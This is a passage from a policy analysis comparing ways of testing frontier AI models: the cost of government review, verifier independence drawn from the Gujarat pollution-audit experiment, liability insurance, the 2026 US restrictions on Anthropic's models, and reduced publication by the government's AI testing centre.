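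The table probably overstates the loss if every developer has to wait equally long, because a rival's next model would arrive later too. The loss is also smaller if the review happens while the developer is still working on safeguards. OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks for its own reasons, and a government review during those weeks might not have delayed it further.

Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. The government took Anthropic's Fable off the market over security fears soon after its launch, so the company still lost some of its most valuable weeks and also disappointed customers. The last column counts only the developer's losses. If a failure also cost other people $20 billion, half the reduction in risk would be enough to justify the same wait for society.

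That argument supports a review only if the review finds faults. A 90-day review has no advantage if officials could have finished the same tests in 14 days. Ball also argues that developers learn how to improve their safeguards from large-scale public use, which a review postpones. A limited release, like the one OpenAI chose for Astra's most advanced hacking functions, still gives developers some of that experience.

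A company can plan for a fixed month of review, but Ball's sharpest complaint was about a wait with no known end. In June, nobody inside or outside the administration seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval for a broad release. Ball warned that investors had paid for data centres expecting customers around the world, and that restricting the best models to perhaps a hundred companies could cause a market panic.

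### Small developers

Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Whether the cost keeps the start-up out depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold in California and New York, and 0.025% for a company with $20 billion.

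Revenue thresholds protect smaller companies from this burden, but a company just below the threshold pays nothing while one just above it pays the full amount. Thresholds can also exempt a rich laboratory that has little revenue. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would solve both problems, provided that the duty to be tested depended on the model rather than on revenue. The laboratory would still have to pass the tests, but larger companies or taxpayers would cover most of the cost. Similarly, the FDA waives its fee for a small company's first drug but still reviews the drug.

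### The five options side by side

In this table, "data" means a budget, a legal text, a published estimate or a recorded case. "Inference" means a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Option | Public cost | Developer's cost | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | £60 million a year planned for UK AISI and up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 (data); $100 million or more for a compulsory US system (inference) | Mainly staff time and secure access, unless the law adds fees (inference) | Up to 30 days of government access under the US order, plus any time for trusted partners (data) |
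| Supervised developer testing | Less per model than government testing, but enough for expert inspectors (inference) | Probably the highest, because the developer runs tests that it didn't choose (inference) | Months for one Chinese chatbot, and six to ten months or more for US drugs (data) |
| Licensed outside verification | A licensing office, for which the FRONTIER Act authorises no money (data); tens of millions of dollars a year if it checks the verifiers' work properly (inference) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for an ordinary AI audit, by the Chamber's estimate (data); millions for a frontier developer (inference) | None required by the FRONTIER Act (data); weeks if a law made approval a condition of release (inference) |
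| Developer testing with disclosure | A small office to read reports and investigate (inference) | The developer's usual tests, plus reporting (inference) | No waiting period under SB 53, but the report is due by release day (data) |
| Self-certification | Very little until something goes wrong (inference) | About €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system in the EU, before any new quality management system (data); whatever a frontier developer chooses to spend (inference) | No outside review for most high-risk systems in the EU (data) |

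## Whose results can be believed

Outsiders may doubt a test's result even if the test was cheap, quick and expertly run. They have two main reasons: a private tester may try to please the company that pays it, and a government may hide or distort what it finds. Economists have measured the first problem in other industries and run a large experiment on it, but nobody has yet done the same for AI. The evidence about governments is more anecdotal, but some of it comes from American AI policy in 2026.

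### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the high court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, but audit teams needed technical qualifications, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate if it filed inaccurate reports.

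Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

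- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced "back-checks", measuring a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700

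The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had engineers back-check a sample of those plants too. In this table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of it.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central fee |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
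| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the problem wasn't simply that the regulator had certified dishonest people.

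Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened to close plants at more than ten times the limit or cut off their power. A few extreme readings made the average fall larger. When the researchers capped those readings, the fall was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

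The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

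### Factory inspections and credit ratings

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global companies, and published their findings in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2016. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit rather than its customer, when they had audited the factory before, and when their team had less training. The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. The finding about training suggests that incompetence, as well as dishonesty, can produce a clean report, and it is hard to tell from the report which was responsible.

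Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked a grade could hire another agency. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure doesn't prove bias, since the agencies also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall.

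Two papers that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to proving it. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency and found that the team monitoring securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies plausibly had more business to lose.

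### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles the rating agencies' market more closely than Gujarat's. It has about five developers and perhaps a handful of qualified verifiers, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of auditors and a numerical limit. The rating agencies also had few competitors and large repeat customers, and they rated complicated new products with no long record.

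A small market can encourage honesty, because if a model caused a disaster, everyone would remember which verifier had just approved it. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but point out that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulators. A verifier with three clients would also lose a third of its income if one of them left.

The FRONTIER Act's vague standard of "acceptable" risk probably makes the problem worse, because it would make lenient testing even harder to prove. To be lenient, an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, which an engineer could expose by taking the same measurement ten days later. An AI verifier could be lenient without lying, by attacking a slightly easier target, stopping after fewer attempts, or deciding that a worrying transcript was ambiguous. It might do this without noticing,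 since some psychologists doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

Gujarat's 29% shouldn't be applied to AI evaluators, since some of the best-known ones take no fees and their staff often chose the work because they worry about AI. Their weak point is access, which is why METR worried about discouraging future invitations. A central fund wouldn't fix that unless the law also gave the verifier a right to enter.

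### Assigned verifiers, pooled fees and back-checks

If a regulator assigns the verifiers, a developer can't dismiss one for finding too many problems. But each new AI verifier has to learn the developer's systems and gain access to its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting with a new client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Two or three years might suit AI, although the factory study suggests that familiarity makes auditors more lenient. Random assignment also needs several verifiers who can do the same work, so it wouldn't work for biological weapons testing if only one verifier could do it.

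Assignment works best with pooled fees, because a developer that pays an assigned verifier directly can still delay payment or offer extra work. The ARI blueprint combines assignment with pooled fees. Someone then has to set the fee, and if it is too low, verifiers won't be able to afford to take the measurements, as used to happen with auditors in Gujarat. The pooled fund would still get its money from the same few companies, so the law should make their payments compulsory.

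*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let developers hire their own auditors without the protections of a licensing system. Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, so it isn't neutral, but its criticism is consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

Back-checks are harder to copy. If five developers each had two assessments a year, re-checking 20% would cover only two, and a verifier might go a year without facing a re-check. With so few assessments, the regulator could re-check them all, but repeating a whole test might only show that two honest testers can disagree. Back-checkers would get clearer answers to narrower questions, such as whether the verifier tested the version that went on sale, ran as many attempts as it reported, and left out any failures.

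Lawmakers can also restrict the other business that a verifier does with its clients. American laws passed after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis did this for company auditors and rating agencies. For AI, the restrictions could cover consulting, shares in the developer, free computing credits, and jobs at a company soon after examining it. But each restriction reduces the number of eligible experts, who are already too few, and evaluators may struggle to survive on audits alone. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations and so risk depending on the companies they assess.

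Charitable money is one alternative. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Its donors included Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Brundage said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Even if he is right, the list shows how hard it is to find donors who care about AI audits but have no stake in the outcome.

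### Insurers with money at risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in AI Frontiers, proposes replacing the verifier's incentive by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would have to pay for the damage out of its own capital.

Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that uses all of it. The insurer's expected loss is $100 million a year, so it has to charge at least that. If better safeguards would halve the risk, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $50 million. If it gives the full discount for safeguards that don't work, it loses $50 million a year on average, while a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

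LawAI also argues that insurers can have a reason to prevent harm that their customers ignore. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their added safety, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street has fewer claims to pay.

The first difficulty is that the disaster might cost far more than the policy covers. If it did $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would bear only a tenth of the loss and would have too little reason to demand expensive safeguards. Insurers are also slow to learn whether they have priced a rare disaster correctly. One that charged almost nothing for a 1% annual risk would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰), and until a claim came, its managers would appear to have priced the risk well.

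Insurers may also be unwilling to provide cover. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, blamed the technology's "black box" nature. If no insurer offered cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

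Insurers also need someone to tell them how dangerous a model is. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes cyber insurance as a discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price their customers' risks without being able to check or improve their security. Insurance could still help with the payment problem, because a verifier that worked for the insurer would have a client that loses money when a report is too favourable.

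Other proposals spread the losses differently, and each has its own weakness:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity, from Trout (2024) | Large developers must join a public scheme and pay according to their risk | The government sets the price, so the public has to trust its judgement after all |
| Shared liability, from Oxford Law Blogs (2025) | Developers pay for one another's catastrophes, which gives them a reason to watch each other | They may also gain a shared reason to keep accidents quiet |
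| Catastrophe bonds, from AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* | Investors put up money and lose it if a defined AI disaster happens; until then, the developer pays them a return | Someone has to define the disaster in advance |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred anyone who wasn't a US national, including foreign staff at American companies, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users the next day. On June 26, Anthropic said the government would let it offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The department lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from July 1. This chronology comes from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

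The television station KQ2 reported that the government was concerned users could get around the models' guardrails. That was a serious reason to act, since Anthropic had said in April that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. The department's AI lab tested Anthropic's new filter before Fable 5 returned, so the reversal had at least some technical basis.

The order was still poorly suited to its stated purpose. An American criminal could exploit a weak guardrail as easily as a foreign one, and the ban shut out foreign security staff who were using the models for defence. The order probably relied on export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available, and they are designed to restrict foreign access.

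There were also reasons to suspect other motives. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the two sides were in court. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models, had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These facts don't show that politics or a rival's complaint caused the order. The administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same month, which suggests hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation.

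Chatham House called the approach "volatile" and described a shift towards "ad hoc government control". The government had published no standard for how hard a guardrail had to be to defeat. Nobody outside government could therefore check whether Fable 5 failed the standard on June 12 or met it on June 30, and officials had no good way to prove that their decision was sound, even if it was.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

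Three days before the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, though testing would continue. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department had also removed, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

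The centre still published some model assessments during the pause. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of publications includes later items on the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July. All the model assessments listed since June are of Chinese models, as were most of the earlier ones, so the instruction may have changed less than it seemed from the headlines.

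This selection can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. They learn that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting hacking operations, but can't look up how American models did in comparable tests. The published evaluations of Chinese models have also narrowed. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told CAISI to study in its AI Action Plan.

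The centre's mandate adds to the doubt. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's duties include evaluating American models, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A bad result for an American model could make the last two duties harder to carry out.

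PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might speed up urgent decisions, but it could also let political staff see a result before anyone decides whether to publish it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result.

Governments have distorted results in other fields. The EPA's inspector general found in 2003 that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House persuaded the agency to add reassuring statements about New York's air to its press releases and delete cautionary ones. In China, where a city's air quality could affect its officials' careers, Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found suspicious clusters of readings just below a pollution cut-off in about half the cities they studied. Private auditors in Gujarat produced the same pattern. When China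 later automated its monitoring stations, Michael Greenstone and three colleagues found that reported levels of one pollutant immediately rose by 35%.

### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reasons to withhold some findings. If they publish that a model can break into a particular kind of system, criminals learn which model to use and spies learn which one to steal. The *Journal* linked the instruction CAISI received to growing fears that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible", but agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical for national security.

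Secrecy is much easier to justify for test questions, methods and unfixed flaws than for the name of the model, the date of the test, the type of danger and a broad result. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and UK AISI published Astra's success on Zero Energy. Once a developer has announced that its model is dangerous, a government gains little by hiding a test result that confirms this, and the public has even more reason to want to know about a result that contradicts it.

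Secrecy can also hide incompetence. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. If its work on the benchmark suffers, few people outside government will be able to tell.

In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for documents about the White House's testing framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

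### Whom the public and other governments trust

Americans distrust the government and companies about equally on AI. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A Gallup poll the same year asked who should test AI for safety and let people choose more than one answer. Nearly three-quarters of Americans chose independent experts, about half chose the government, and fewer still chose the companies themselves.

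The Gallup result supports outside verification, but only as long as the public believes the experts are independent. Gallup didn't tell respondents who would pay the experts. Both surveys took place before the events of June 2026, which could have changed public opinion in either direction.

People abroad are unlikely to accept an American result just because an American agency endorses it. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% who trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

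Governments also have practical reasons to doubt each other's tests. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The export-control order ended that access days later, Chatham House reports. A European regulator that relied on American tests would have had neither the model nor a published result to examine. Aviation authorities used to accept each other's certificates much more readily, but European officials did their own review before letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again.

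Joint testing makes results somewhat easier to believe. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly published the assessment of Kimi K3, neither could easily change the conclusion without the other noticing. A joint assessment of an American model would be more persuasive, because the two governments' interests differ more there.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Someone could repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI auditors, though not at first with frontier developers, because there are too few. If the false-report rates from Gujarat applied, 40 audits by company-chosen verifiers would produce about 12 false passes, and 40 by assigned verifiers would produce about two. With only five audits in each group, we would expect one or two false passes from the company-chosen verifiers and close to zero from the assigned ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

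Ordinary AI products, such as hiring software, would provide enough cases. Connecticut's pilot allows the state to approve up to five verification organisations, according to AI Frontiers. The state could assign verifiers at random to half of the participating companies and let the other half choose. Every verifier should work in both groups, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. Some products should contain planted faults that the verifiers don't know about. A large gap between the groups would be strong evidence against letting frontier developers choose their own verifiers. A small gap would weaken the case for assignment, although frontier developers have more influence over a verifier than a small software company does.

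To judge whether a government's test results can be believed, outsiders need to know what it found and didn't publish. CAISSI could seal each finished report and immediately publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone later edited the file. It could publish most reports after a year and show the rest to congressional investigators with security clearances. The investigators could then check whether bad results for American models had stayed secret more often than bad results for Chinese ones. They would also need a list of every test CAISSI had started, because it could otherwise avoid an awkward result by never finishing the report.
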